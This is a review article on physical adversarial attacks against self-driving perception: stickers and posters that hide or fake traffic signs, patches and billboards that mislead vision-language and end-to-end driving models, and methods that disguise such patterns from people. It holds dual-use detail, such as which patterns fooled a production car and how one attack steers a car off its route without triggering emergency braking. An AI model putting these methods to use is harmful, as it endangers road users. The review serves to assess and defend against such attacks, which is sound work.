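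Averaged over distance, the attacks succeeded in 5% to 71% of frames across the five combinations of attack and detector. Yet the car stopped at the line in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks were weakest at the distances that mattered most for braking. With the attack by Zhao and colleagues, for example, the detector YOLO v3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

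The highest average success rate, 71% for RP2 against YOLO v2, also overstates the attack's effect. Five of the nine distance bands lie beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 never detected even the unaltered sign, yet these bands count as almost complete successes. In the four closer bands, the attack succeeded in only 35% of frames on average.

Earlier attackers had not designed their patterns around a car's approach. They simulated many sign sizes and gave each equal weight, whereas a real camera records far more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large, close one. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ has a width in the image of $s = fL/D$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If the car drives at a steady speed $v$ and the camera takes $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames for each unit of image size is

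$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2} .$$

The camera therefore records about four times as many frames per pixel of size at 50 pixels as at 100. Wang and colleagues weighted the sizes accordingly and included only distances at which a miss could still change the outcome. The redesigned attacks made the simulated car run the stop line in 10% to 100% of runs, depending on the attack and the speed, and in about 70% on average.

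The original result of zero also depended on the settings. With braking limited to 3.4 m/s², the unimproved attack on YOLO v5 made the car run the line at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Without any redesign, an adversarial T-shirt that hides a pedestrian caused collisions in 47% of runs. The tracker and the braking distance defeated some attacks in some conditions, so the simulations do not show that a car can withstand every attack.

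### Thirty combinations on production cars

Several of the same researchers then tested real cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from leading US brands. They list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but do not disclose which four they used. All four cars detect signs with a camera and show them to the driver. One recognises only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one, labelled C2, both.

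The researchers rebuilt the three hiding attacks from the simulator study, because these had already transferred between research models in physical tests. They computed each pattern on YOLO v5 and on Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Three attacks, two source models and five recognition functions gave 30 combinations. Each car drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

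| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a production car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, they hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. One of these used RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used the attack by Zhao and colleagues computed on YOLO v5. C2 still recognised every altered speed-limit sign. The attack with the best published transfer rate, which its developers had also shown working on an unnamed commercial vehicle, failed on all four cars.

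One car, C2, was more vulnerable than the average suggests. An attacker with no knowledge of its software could reliably hide a stop sign from it with a pattern whose published transfer rate was below 20%.

Poor reproduction probably does not explain why the attacks failed. The original code was not available, but the rebuilt versions fooled their source models about as often as the originals had, or more often. Maps do not explain the failures either, since no map includes a temporary sign on a car-park roof.

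However, three runs are few, since an attack that worked half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023, but that figure is the combined market share of the five candidate brands, so it assumes that one model represents everything its maker sells.

### Spatial memorisation

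While looking for the cause of the failures, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars store signs by location. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars, including C2, still treated the sign as present. Their displays either showed the speed limit as the car passed the empty spot or kept showing the stop sign until the car reached it. By contrast, ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds.

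The researchers call this spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign's type and position until it has driven past. This suits normal driving, because the car still has the sign stored if a truck briefly blocks the view. It also means that a hiding attack must work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to work only once.

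Suppose that a car gets $n$ chances to store a sign and that the attack wins each one independently with probability $p$. The chances of success over the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hiding}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{appearing}} = 1 - (1-p)^n .$$

Over ten chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time succeeds on all ten in $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of approaches. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time succeeds at least once in $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$, nearly twice as often.

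In practice, the success rate changes with distance, and the number of chances depends on the car's speed. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into $k$ stretches, measure the attack's frame-level success $f_i$ in each, and calculate

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} f_i^{\,d/(kvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(kvt)} .$$

SysHA is the estimated system-level success of a hiding attack, and SysAA is that of an appearing attack. The car travels at speed $v$ and normally detects the sign at distance $d$, and $t$ is the shortest detection time that lets it store a sign. The car therefore gets about $d/(vt)$ chances to store the sign.

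Suppose a hiding attack works in 80% of frames at every distance, with a detection distance of 30 metres and a storage time of one second. At 10 metres per second, or about 22 mph, the car gets three chances to detect the object, and the attack succeeds in 51% of approaches. At 5 mph, the car gets about 13 chances, and the attack succeeds in only 5%. By this formula, the slow driving in the production-car tests made the attacks less likely to succeed, so the same patterns might work better at normal speeds.

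The researchers then applied the formula to new outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, averaging the results over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second:

| Hiding attack on a stop sign | Frames won | Estimated success with memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
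| Average of all three on six other detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

Accounting for memorisation raises the estimated success of appearing attacks, whereas it lowers that of hiding attacks. Zhao and colleagues developed both kinds, and in white-box tests their hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as their appearing attack. With memorisation included, the appearing attack has the higher estimated success rate, at 87.6% against 45.1%. Nesting a short-range pattern inside a long-range one, as Zhao and colleagues proposed, also matters less than it seemed. When Wang and colleagues added this design to an RP2 appearing attack, its frame-level success rate rose by 22 percentage points, but its estimated system-level success rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

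### What independence leaves out

These calculations treat frames as independent, but frames within one approach share the same weather, print and angle to the sun. Suppose a hiding attack works throughout 90% of approaches and fails throughout the rest. It still succeeds in 90% of frames, but it also succeeds in 90% of approaches, not the calculated 35%. Similarly, an appearing attack that works throughout 10% of approaches and fails throughout the rest succeeds in 10% of approaches, not 65%. When successes cluster like this, a formula that assumes independence underestimates hiding attacks and overestimates appearing ones. The production-car results suggest clustering, since every combination worked either in all three runs or in none.

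The metrics also use the share of frames in which an attack succeeds as its chance of succeeding for a whole storage period. If one clear view within that period were enough for the car to store the sign, hiding the sign would be harder than SysHA suggests. SysAA gives a late detection the same value as an early one. That may be fair for a speed limit shown on a dashboard, but a false stop sign detected from five metres away is unlikely to make the car stop in time.

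Memorisation cannot explain all the failed attacks either. The only car that any attack fooled, C2, stores signs, while C1, the car that does not store them, recognised the stop sign despite all six patterns. Wang and colleagues call memorisation only one possible major factor. Poor transfer to unfamiliar perception models could also explain the failures, and their tests could not separate the two explanations because the cars' software is closed.

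### Making production cars see signs

If memorisation favours appearing attacks, they should do better on production cars, and the one substantial test so far fits this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues present DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make posters that detectors misclassify as signs. They tested it on cars from two leading brands, using posters designed for the camera to detect as a 5 km/h speed limit sign and, for one of the cars, a "Children Crossing" sign.

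Each car drove past each set-up ten times, with the poster directly ahead or off to one side. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. After every run, the team moved the car away and made sure it had cleared its memory, so one success could not carry over into the next run. The false sign appeared in 97% of all runs.

This is compatible with the 6.67% from the earlier tests, because those attacks had to keep a car from ever storing a real sign, whereas a DiffSign poster had to be detected only once. The two experiments also used different cars and signs.

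The patterns also transfer differently. In a digital comparison on eight stop-sign detectors, the appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues fooled its source model in 98.6% of images, but fooled each of the other seven in at most 20.4%. DiffSign's rates ranged from 42% to 100%. There are too many differences to tell how much of the 97% comes from memorisation and how much from better transfer. A fair comparison would make hiding and appearing attacks with the same method and test them on the same cars.

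Both experiments judged success by what the car displayed. A false speed limit on the dashboard may mislead a driver, but neither test measured whether the car slowed down. Ma and colleagues tested the car's response only in simulation, using a stop sign. The simulated car stopped for the DiffSign pattern in all ten runs and never stopped for three rival patterns. They attribute the difference to detection range. In a separate outdoor test, YOLO v3 detected the DiffSign poster from up to 30 metres away, but the pattern by Zhao and colleagues only from about 15 metres. An appearing attack in principle needs to fool the detector only briefly, but it must do so early enough for the car to react.

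### When separate safety functions intervene

Signs are unusual because misreading one often leads to nothing worse than a wrong display. Errors about the car ahead or the lane lines directly affect speed and steering. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated how well emergency braking and an attentive driver could counter such errors in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*.

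They ran OpenPilot, the driver-assistance software that Sato and colleagues had attacked, through six simulated motorway situations. They altered the perception model's output directly, by amounts that earlier patch attacks had produced, rather than putting patches in the simulated scene. Their experiments therefore assume that the attack on perception has already succeeded. In one set of runs, they added 10 to 38 metres to the measured distance to the car ahead. In another, they shifted the curve that the OpenPilot car was trying to follow, and in a third they combined the two errors.

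With no safety function switched on, every run under attack ended in a collision or a lane departure. Even without an attack, OpenPilot had accidents in 12 of 120 runs, ten of them when the car ahead braked to a stop.

The share of accidents that each safeguard prevented depended on the type of attack:

| Safeguard | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the corrupted distance | 19% | 40% | 26% |
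| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Simulated driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |

The first column shows why a safety function needs its own source of information. Emergency braking prevented only a fifth of the accidents when it relied on the same corrupted distance as the software it was supposed to check, but all of them when it had its own sensor. Although emergency braking is not designed to keep a car in its lane, it also prevented about 40% of the accidents from a false curve, because it stopped the car behind the vehicle ahead before the car could drift out of its lane.

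The simulated driver reacted after a 2.5-second delay and followed fixed rules, such as braking after a collision warning or steering back after getting too close to a lane line. Faster reactions helped most with false curves. Reacting after one second prevented 77.5% of those accidents, while reacting after 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. These figures assume that the driver notices the problem and responds correctly every time, so they do not measure how real drivers behave.

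Adding safeguards did not always help. Under the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, emergency braking and limits on OpenPilot's commands together prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues blame emergency braking, which had priority over the driver, but the command limits, or their interaction with the driver, look like a more likely cause. Without emergency braking, the driver and the command limits prevented just 38%, so adding it improved the result.

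### Models that turn images directly into a path

Some newer systems use an end-to-end driving model, which takes in camera images and produces a path or a driving decision. These systems have no separate list of objects for a tracker or planner to check. Some of the models are vision-language models. Researchers have attacked several end-to-end models, but the published success rates measure very different things.

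*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models in the driving simulator CARLA, with patches on a bus-shelter advertisement near a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. The models recommended the attacker's unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without a patch, they gave inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames.

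These percentages count recommendations, not crashes. However, the errors lasted an average of six to eight sampled frames, half a second apart, which is three to four seconds of driving. Waiting for three or five frames to agree would not have filtered them out.

The model LeapVAD sometimes detected the danger and still recommended the unsafe action. With the patch in view at the crossing, it mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but recommended driving on in 68.4%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of frames. A safeguard that checked only whether the model had detected the pedestrian would have missed those cases.

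*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the highest-scoring one. The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in which other road users do not react to the car. A simulated patch on a nearby vehicle raised the collision rate of the most vulnerable planner, DiffusionDrive, from 1.3% to 13.6%. A patch with a random texture raised it only to 2.2%, so the pattern mattered, not just the presence of a patch. For the other three planners, the rate rose by one to seven percentage points.

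The paper's most striking figure, a collision rate of about 50%, comes from altering the camera image digitally, not from a patch. The paper's "attack success rate" is a poor measure of danger. For one planner, the designed patch scored 50.8% and the random patch 47.8%, although only the designed patch raised the collision rate.

In a closed-loop test, each action changes the next camera images, so the model may recover from its first mistake and the attack has to keep working. Recorded drives cannot show this. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop attacks on two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that reasons in words before choosing a path. Attacks on the path succeeded 72.0% of the time against Alpamayo1 and 48.0% against Alpamayo1.5. Attacks on the content of the reasoning succeeded in 48% to 62% of cases against Alpamayo1 and in 40% to 44% against Alpamayo1.5. These attacks perturbed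 the model's input, so their success rates do not translate directly into rates for a printed artefact beside a road.

An attacker can also use the closed loop. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, an attack in which a vehicle with a screen on its back drives ahead of the target. A camera on the lead vehicle records how the target responds, and software changes the pattern on the screen when the target starts to return to its own route. The aim is to lead the target to a different destination while it keeps driving normally.

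In CARLA, the attack worked on 34 of 39 routes against each of two models, SimLingo, which uses language, and TCP, which does not. Across both models, it worked less often on longer routes, falling from 25 of 26 routes with one junction to 20 of 26 with three. Sun and colleagues also report hijacking a small model car indoors, with a phone screen on the car in front. This shows that the patterns can work through a real camera, but the test conditions were very different from real traffic.

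JackZebra avoids most of the safeguards that stopped earlier attacks. It creates no imminent collision to trigger emergency braking, and its screen goes blank at red lights and stop signs so that the target vehicle obeys them as usual. Comparing the vehicle's path with the planned route could reveal the diversion. Otherwise, passengers are the most likely to notice, but only if they know the way.

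## How attacks are made to look ordinary, or are hidden from people

An attack that fools a car for several seconds is in people's view for just as long. Making the pattern fainter rarely solves this, because faint patterns are usually lost in printing or in the camera image. Attackers have instead made visible patterns look as if they belong on the road, moved them to places where people seldom look, shown them only briefly, or used light that people cannot see. Each method restricts what the attacker can do, which usually makes the attack weaker. The benefit is called "stealth", which in most papers means that the attack looks natural. Many of these papers include no test of this with people.

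### Adding appearance to the objective

The usual way to make a pattern look ordinary is to add a second term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{attack}} + w\, L_{\text{appearance}} .$$

The first term falls as the model gets closer to the error the attacker wants. The second falls as the pattern gets closer to the desired look, and the weight $w$ sets how much that look counts. The size penalty in RP2 is a simple example of the second term. So is the penalty $c\|\delta\|_2$ in one of the earliest digital attacks, which Yan and Yin write as $\min_\delta\; c\|\delta\|_2 + \text{Loss}(x+\delta,\, l)$, where $l$ is the label the attacker wants. Both penalties favour small changes. Newer appearance terms favour resemblance to something familiar, such as a stain or a logo, and allow large changes.

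In *NaturalADV*, von Stein took a billboard patch that caused a simulated car to crash and gradually made it look more like an ordinary picture, to see what happens as the weight on appearance rises. The weights on appearance and attack always added up to one. Von Stein measured the resemblance with SSIM, a score based on brightness, contrast and structure that equals 1 for identical images.

| Weight on appearance | Resemblance to the ordinary picture (SSIM) | Crash rate | Average distance from the road's centre |
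|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 53% | 2.75 m |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 22% | 2.45 m |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 18% | 2.37 m |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 2% | 2.31 m |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0% | 2.21 m |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0% | 2.24 m |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 2.23 m |

The attack weakened before the patch came to look ordinary. Giving resemblance a weight of 0.10 cut the crash rate by more than half without making the patch look any more like the ordinary picture. At 0.75, the patch no longer caused any crashes, although it was only halfway to the ordinary picture by the resemblance score. Even at 0.90, it kept the colours of the original attack. The experiment covers one kind of patch in one simulated setting, and an attack made with a better method might lose strength more slowly. Few other papers vary the weight and record both effects.

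### Familiar styles and pictures

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, developed an early method of this kind, called AdvCam. The attacker supplies a picture of the desired style, such as stains or snow, and the software minimises

$$(L_s + L_c + L_m) + \lambda\, L_{adv} .$$

The style loss $L_s$ compares the pattern with the style picture by which visual features occur together, regardless of where in the image they are. The pattern can therefore take on the texture of snow without copying any particular patch. The content loss $L_c$ keeps the object recognisable, and $L_m$ smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels. Here the weight $\lambda$ is on the attack term, so raising it strengthens the attack but weakens the disguise.

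On 2,000 ordinary photographs, raising $\lambda$ tenfold increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the altered area from 40 by 40 pixels to 120 by 120 increased it by up to 40%. Both changes relax the disguise, but Duan and colleagues did not score the appearance at each setting, so the study does not show how much worse the results looked.

Duan and colleagues also printed patterns meant to make a classifier read a tree trunk as a street sign. An undisguised attack succeeded only when it could shift pixels by half the full brightness range, which gave a garish pattern, whereas AdvCam's pattern looked like bark. In another test, stains on a street sign made the classifier read it as a barber's shop. Duan and colleagues write that people could hardly detect these stains, but they did not test this on the signs. The 130 people in their study judged digital pictures of other objects,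 such as mailboxes and backpacks.

Two later methods brought familiar pictures to vehicle camouflage. UPC (Universal Physical Camouflage, 2020) keeps the pattern close to a chosen natural image, such as a photograph of an animal. DAS (Dual Attention Suppression, 2021) draws the model's attention away from the car and builds the pattern around a familiar image so that people are less likely to notice odd distortions. In both cases, the picture may be familiar but is unusual on a car door, so the car looks decorated rather than ordinary.

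An attacker can also start from something that already belongs at the roadside. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, slightly altered company logos so that a sign classifier would classify them as traffic signs. They also made custom signs by filling a shape or a few words on a blank disc with whatever colours worked best. They penalised large changes to the logos but not to the custom signs, where the changes only had to stay inside the shape or words.

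In drive-by tests at 16 km/h, the custom signs produced the chosen label in 96.5% of the frames in which the system detected a sign, compared with 52.5% for the logos. The tests used only two signs of each kind, so they are weak evidence that the subtler logos work less well. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that one logo's target label was harder to produce, and in simulation the logos did better than the custom signs.

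A follow-up, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), tailored the changes to speed-limit signs. It described them as less noticeable to people and reported that they consistently fooled a commercial car. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) attributes the improvement to applying a new batch of random transformations at each optimisation step.

### Letting an image generator draw the attack

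All of these methods adjust pixels and then try to keep the result from looking strange. DiffSign, the 2025 method whose posters fooled two production cars, instead searches the pictures an image generator can produce. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description. Ma and colleagues describe a stop sign but replace the word "STOP" with something else, such as a painted ghost. Software then adjusts the starting noise and the generator's internal representation of the text until a detector identifies the picture as a stop sign. The attacker gives up control of individual pixels, but every candidate looks like a drawing or street art.

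The loss again has two parts, $L = L_s + \lambda L_d$. The detection loss $L_d$ measures how far the detector's confidence in a stop sign falls short of the detection threshold. The similarity loss $L_s$ uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to check that the picture contains the ghost.

Ma and colleagues removed or added parts of the method and measured the success rate in digital simulation:

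| Version | Stop sign | Chinese speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| No style reference | 82.2% | 14.6% |
| Imitating a reference image | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Starting from the real sign and changing one feature | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| Without the similarity loss | 88.6% | 81.7% |
| Without the detection loss | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Imitating a particular image lowered the stop-sign attack's success rate by 15 percentage points. The same constraint raised the success rate for the Chinese speed-limit sign by 51 points, because the generator had little information about that sign and the reference image supplied more. A restriction on appearance can therefore strengthen an attack if it also steers the search towards better patterns. Dropping the similarity loss made the stop-sign attack slightly stronger, but the word "STOP" often reappeared, and an image that people also read as a stop sign is not an attack.

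An attacker can remove the word from a stop sign with little effect on the detector, because detectors and people rely on different features. When Ma and colleagues left out the text, the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of images, while people saw one only 19% of the time. The detector's rate fell to 62% without the shape and to 69% without the colour. They made only three pictures for each variant, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall contrast between the detector and people.

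Unlike many earlier attacks, DiffSign was tested with people, and 121 participants judged whether its pictures might appear in daily life. Outdoors, the stop-sign version worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night.

### Posters that look like asphalt

In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues applied a similar idea to the road surface. Their attack, AdvRoad, uses a poster laid flat on the road to make a camera-based detector report a vehicle where there is none. AdvPoster, an earlier attack of this type, optimised the pixels directly and produced a bright abstract pattern.

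AdvRoad trains two networks against each other. One generates posters, and the other learns to distinguish them from more than 2,000 aerial photographs of real road surfaces. The generator's loss measures how well its posters fool both this second network and the vehicle detector. A second stage searches the generator's possible outputs for the poster that works best in a particular scene.

AdvRoad succeeded in 62.6% of attempts on the detector BEVDet, compared with 91% for AdvPoster. On BEVFormer, the rates were 44.5% and 82.6%. On BEVDet, a random pattern succeeded in 8% of attempts and a plain photograph of a vehicle in 30.4%.

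Making the posters look ordinary probably reduces their success rate by more than the difference between 91% and 62.6%. AdvPoster used one poster for every scene, while AdvRoad's figure depends on tailoring each poster to its scene. A random poster from AdvRoad's generator succeeded only 23.4% of the time. An attacker could find a better one, but only by selecting among posters or using a picture of the place.

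The poster's size also matters. Shrinking it from 2 by 4 metres to 1.5 by 3 metres halved the success rate, to 31.3%, but LPIPS, a computer score of how different the scene looks with the poster added, fell by only about a quarter, from 0.147 to 0.112. Enlarging the original poster to 2 by 5 metres raised the success rate only to 67.6%.

Disguise strengthens an attack in one way, by making it harder to defend against. When Wang, He and colleagues retrained the detectors on examples of the posters, AdvPoster's success rate fell below 2%, while AdvRoad's stayed at about 20%. They credit AdvRoad's road-like texture and the variety of posters its generator can produce. The variety may matter more, since a detector can easily learn to ignore a single fixed pattern. Ordinary-looking patterns also cause problems for software that looks for patches and masks them. One such defence left DiffSign with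 a success rate of 83%. Another cut it to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs.

A printed AdvRoad poster succeeded 49.4% of the time in sunlight and 28.3% in shade against a detector that the researchers had trained for their own camera. Wang, He and colleagues say that people would have difficulty detecting the posters, but they support this with the computer score, which they calculated on digital images. The printed colours differed from the digital design, and a two-metre-wide poster in a slightly wrong shade of grey might be quite easy to see.

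### Dirt, damage and odd shapes

An attack disguised as a stain, graffiti or a dent doesn't need a particular design to look plausible, because real ones vary from place to place and have innocent explanations. But the disguise limits which colours and positions the attacker can use. For example, the Dirty Road Patch can use only dull greys, and RP2's graffiti stickers worked from fewer viewpoints than its full-sign poster.

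With solid objects, the attacker can limit how far the surface moves instead of restricting its colour. When Cao and colleagues tightened this limit on a reshaped traffic cone, the cone escaped detection by the perception system less often. This is one of the cleaner measurements of the trade-off between keeping the change small and evading detection, but it doesn't measure how people judge the shape. A cone with two-centimetre lumps might or might not pass for one that a lorry has run over.

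### Patterns in places where people look less

Most sign attacks cover the digits, letters or arrows, which are also what drivers look at. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined the pattern to a narrow ring around the sign's edge, where they expected people to pay less attention. The ring covered less than 10% of the image on average. One loss term kept the ring's colour close to that of the surrounding sign, and another matched the texture once the colours were close enough.

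At its best, the attack fooled each of four sign classifiers in at least 80% of digital images. Ji and colleagues compared ring widths of 2%, 4% and 6% of the image and found that wider rings worked better. They chose 4% after looking at sample images themselves, because the widest ring began to cover the sign's content.

The signs were printed on office paper and photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. They fooled the classifier they were built for in 78.3% of cases and three others in 43% to 52%. Success fell with distance even over this short range. A narrow ring is likely to become less effective with distance on a road too, because it covers fewer pixels as the sign gets smaller in the image. A 4% ring is about five pixels wide when the sign fills a 128-pixel image, but little more than one pixel wide when the sign is 32 pixels across.

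The claim that the ring is stealthy is also weaker than it sounds. The method penalises a colour difference only when it exceeds 12 on a standard scale, but under the guideline that Ji and colleagues cite, differences of 10 or more are clearly noticeable, so the method allows a noticeable ring. The ring may still be inconspicuous, since drivers read the middle of a sign, but Ji and colleagues tested this only with computer scores.

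An attack pattern can also be placed away from the object it targets. In one of Duan and colleagues' digital examples, altered posters on a wall made a classifier label a minivan parked in front of the wall as a traffic light. Inspecting the minivan would have revealed nothing wrong. This method is better suited to attacking classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, than detectors, which look for each object separately.

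### Patterns that appear only briefly

A sticker stays in place until somebody removes it, but a pattern of light or shade can be gone within minutes. The tradeoff is that the attacker has less control over the pattern, because a projector can only add light and a shadow can only darken a sign, usually in a patch with a simple outline.

In a shadow attack, the attacker searches for a shadow outline and position that make a classifier misread a sign. In Ji and colleagues' digital comparison, one such attack was about as successful as the edge patches but changed the average pixel three times as much. So a large change can look like something people see every day. Outdoors, the attacker needs a light source in the right direction and something to cast the shadow, and a shadow cast by the sun moves.

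SLAP, short for Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations, projects a computed pattern of light onto an object such as a stop sign. The attacker can switch the projection on as a car approaches and off again afterwards, which leaves no trace on the object. While it is on, anyone looking at the sign can see it. Bright daylight washes it out, so the attack works best in the dark, when a glowing sign is most conspicuous. Ji and colleagues list the cost of the equipment and its dependence on lighting as the main limits of optical attacks in general.

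Projected light can also slow a perception system down rather than give it a false object to act on. In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) projected patterns that produced many short-lived false detections. The tracker compares each detection with the objects it has on record, and the work grows roughly with the square of the number of objects on record. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 33 metres. The paper calls the attack stealthy because few of the false objects appear in the system's final output. That does not show whether people would notice a wall covered in flickering shapes.

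Pedestrians can display a pattern temporarily without a light source. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues split a picture of a red camellia between two people's T-shirts. Software had altered the flower so that a detector would report a stop sign, while a weighted penalty discouraged changes to the original photograph. One person walks slightly behind the other, so the halves line up only from the viewpoint of the approaching car's camera.

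They tested the attack in the simulator CARLA, with SimLingo doing the driving. One person wearing the whole picture never stopped the car in ten runs, since a T-shirt is much smaller than a stop sign. Two people standing still never stopped it either. Only pairs walking alongside the car, which kept the pattern in view for longer, had any effect:

| What the two walkers wore | Runs in which the car stopped for a supposed stop sign |
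|---|---|
| Altered flower, both halves | 5 of 10 |
| Unaltered flower, both halves | 3 of 10 |
| Altered flower, left half only | 3 of 10 |
| Altered flower, right half only | 2 of 10 |
| Plain T-shirts | 1 of 10 |

With so few runs, chance could easily account for the difference between five stops and three. The unaltered flower also produced more stop-sign reports per pedestrian report than the altered one did. In separate tests on the detector used to design the pattern, the alteration raised the success rate from 0.66% to 32.57%. That advantage may have largely disappeared when the pattern was used on a different model.

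The attack's success seems to have depended largely on the choice of disguise. A picture of a mountain gave poor results, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues chose the camellia because it resembles a stop sign in colour and shape. Anyone may wear a flower on a shirt, which makes the attack easier to deny, but two strangers matching their pace to a car might still attract attention, though this is untested. The attack also requires a car moving slowly enough for people to keep up with it.

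### Differences between the eye and the camera

Physical attacks generally have to be visible, but those that use infrared light or view-dependent printing do not, because the camera receives a different picture from the one people see.

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of human vision. An infrared lamp or laser can therefore add a pattern to the camera's image of a sign, and people at the scene cannot see the pattern however closely they look. A remote assistant viewing the camera's image might see it. Manufacturers usually fit cameras with a filter to block infrared, which distorts colours, so the attack depends on how much infrared the particular filter lets through. The attacker must also keep the source aimed at the target and outshine the infrared in daylight.

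View-dependent printing is the technique behind postcards that change when tilted. Small lenses over the print show one picture from some angles and a second picture from others. Sitawarin and colleagues proposed using this printing to show the driver one traffic sign and the camera another. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the perception model, because the camera receives a picture of a normal sign and the model reads it correctly. For the same reason, training the model to resist adversarial patterns doesn't prevent the attack.

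Sitawarin and colleagues tested three signs with lenses that show two different pictures depending on the viewing angle. They photographed the signs indoors with a phone from 1.9 metres away at three heights, and the classifier identified the expected sign every time with full confidence. They report that the lenses show the two pictures reliably only if the two lines of sight differ by 12.5 to 25 degrees.

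That condition is easy to meet at 1.9 metres but very hard to meet on a road. Two viewpoints at a distance $D$ from the sign must be about $D \tan 12.5^\circ$ apart, which is 5.5 metres at a distance of 25 metres. A camera behind the windscreen is much closer to the driver's eyes than that. If it sits 30 centimetres above them, the two lines of sight differ by 12.5 degrees only within about 1.4 metres of the sign, far too late to affect the car's braking. The driver and the camera would therefore see the same picture for nearly the whole approach. A pedestrian walking up to the sign could also see the picture change.

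## How natural people find attacks in still images

Most claims that a disguise works rest on its designers' judgement. Li and colleagues surveyed 48 papers, 20 of which claimed a natural or stealthy attack. By their count, only five of the 20 tested that claim with people, and 11 ran no experiment to test it. The evidence may be even weaker, because the survey's full table names an evaluation method for only six of the 20, and one of those six relied on computer scores.

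Such claims have become more common. *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, finds them in 7 of 22 papers from before 2020 and 13 of 26 later ones. It gives the earlier share as 21%, but 7 of 22 is about 32%, so the rise to 50% was less steep than reported. Two of the earlier papers also appear twice in the table, and without the duplicates the earlier share is 35%.

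The five tests with people are hard to compare because they measured different things. The test of MeshAdv, an attack on three-dimensional objects, measured whether people still recognised the object. For AdvCam, the style-based attack by Duan and colleagues, people chose between "natural and realistic" and the opposite. For DAS, which builds its pattern around a familiar image, people named the object and scored its naturalness from 1 to 10. In the other two tests, people ranked patches or picked the most natural one, and one of these tests also compared patches with real images. People can recognise a car and still find its paint bizarre, and an attack can rank first among several that all look strange.

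### Rating cars in a simulator

Li and colleagues created the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset to compare several attacks on one scale. It contains 2,688 images of vehicles from the driving simulator CARLA, divided equally among seven conditions. Five are attacks: MeshAdv, AdvCam, DAS, UPC (which imitates a natural picture) and CAMOU (an earlier vehicle camouflage that does not). The two harmless conditions are a clean car and a car painted with an ordinary picture. Within each condition, the images vary in background, light, viewing angle and distance.

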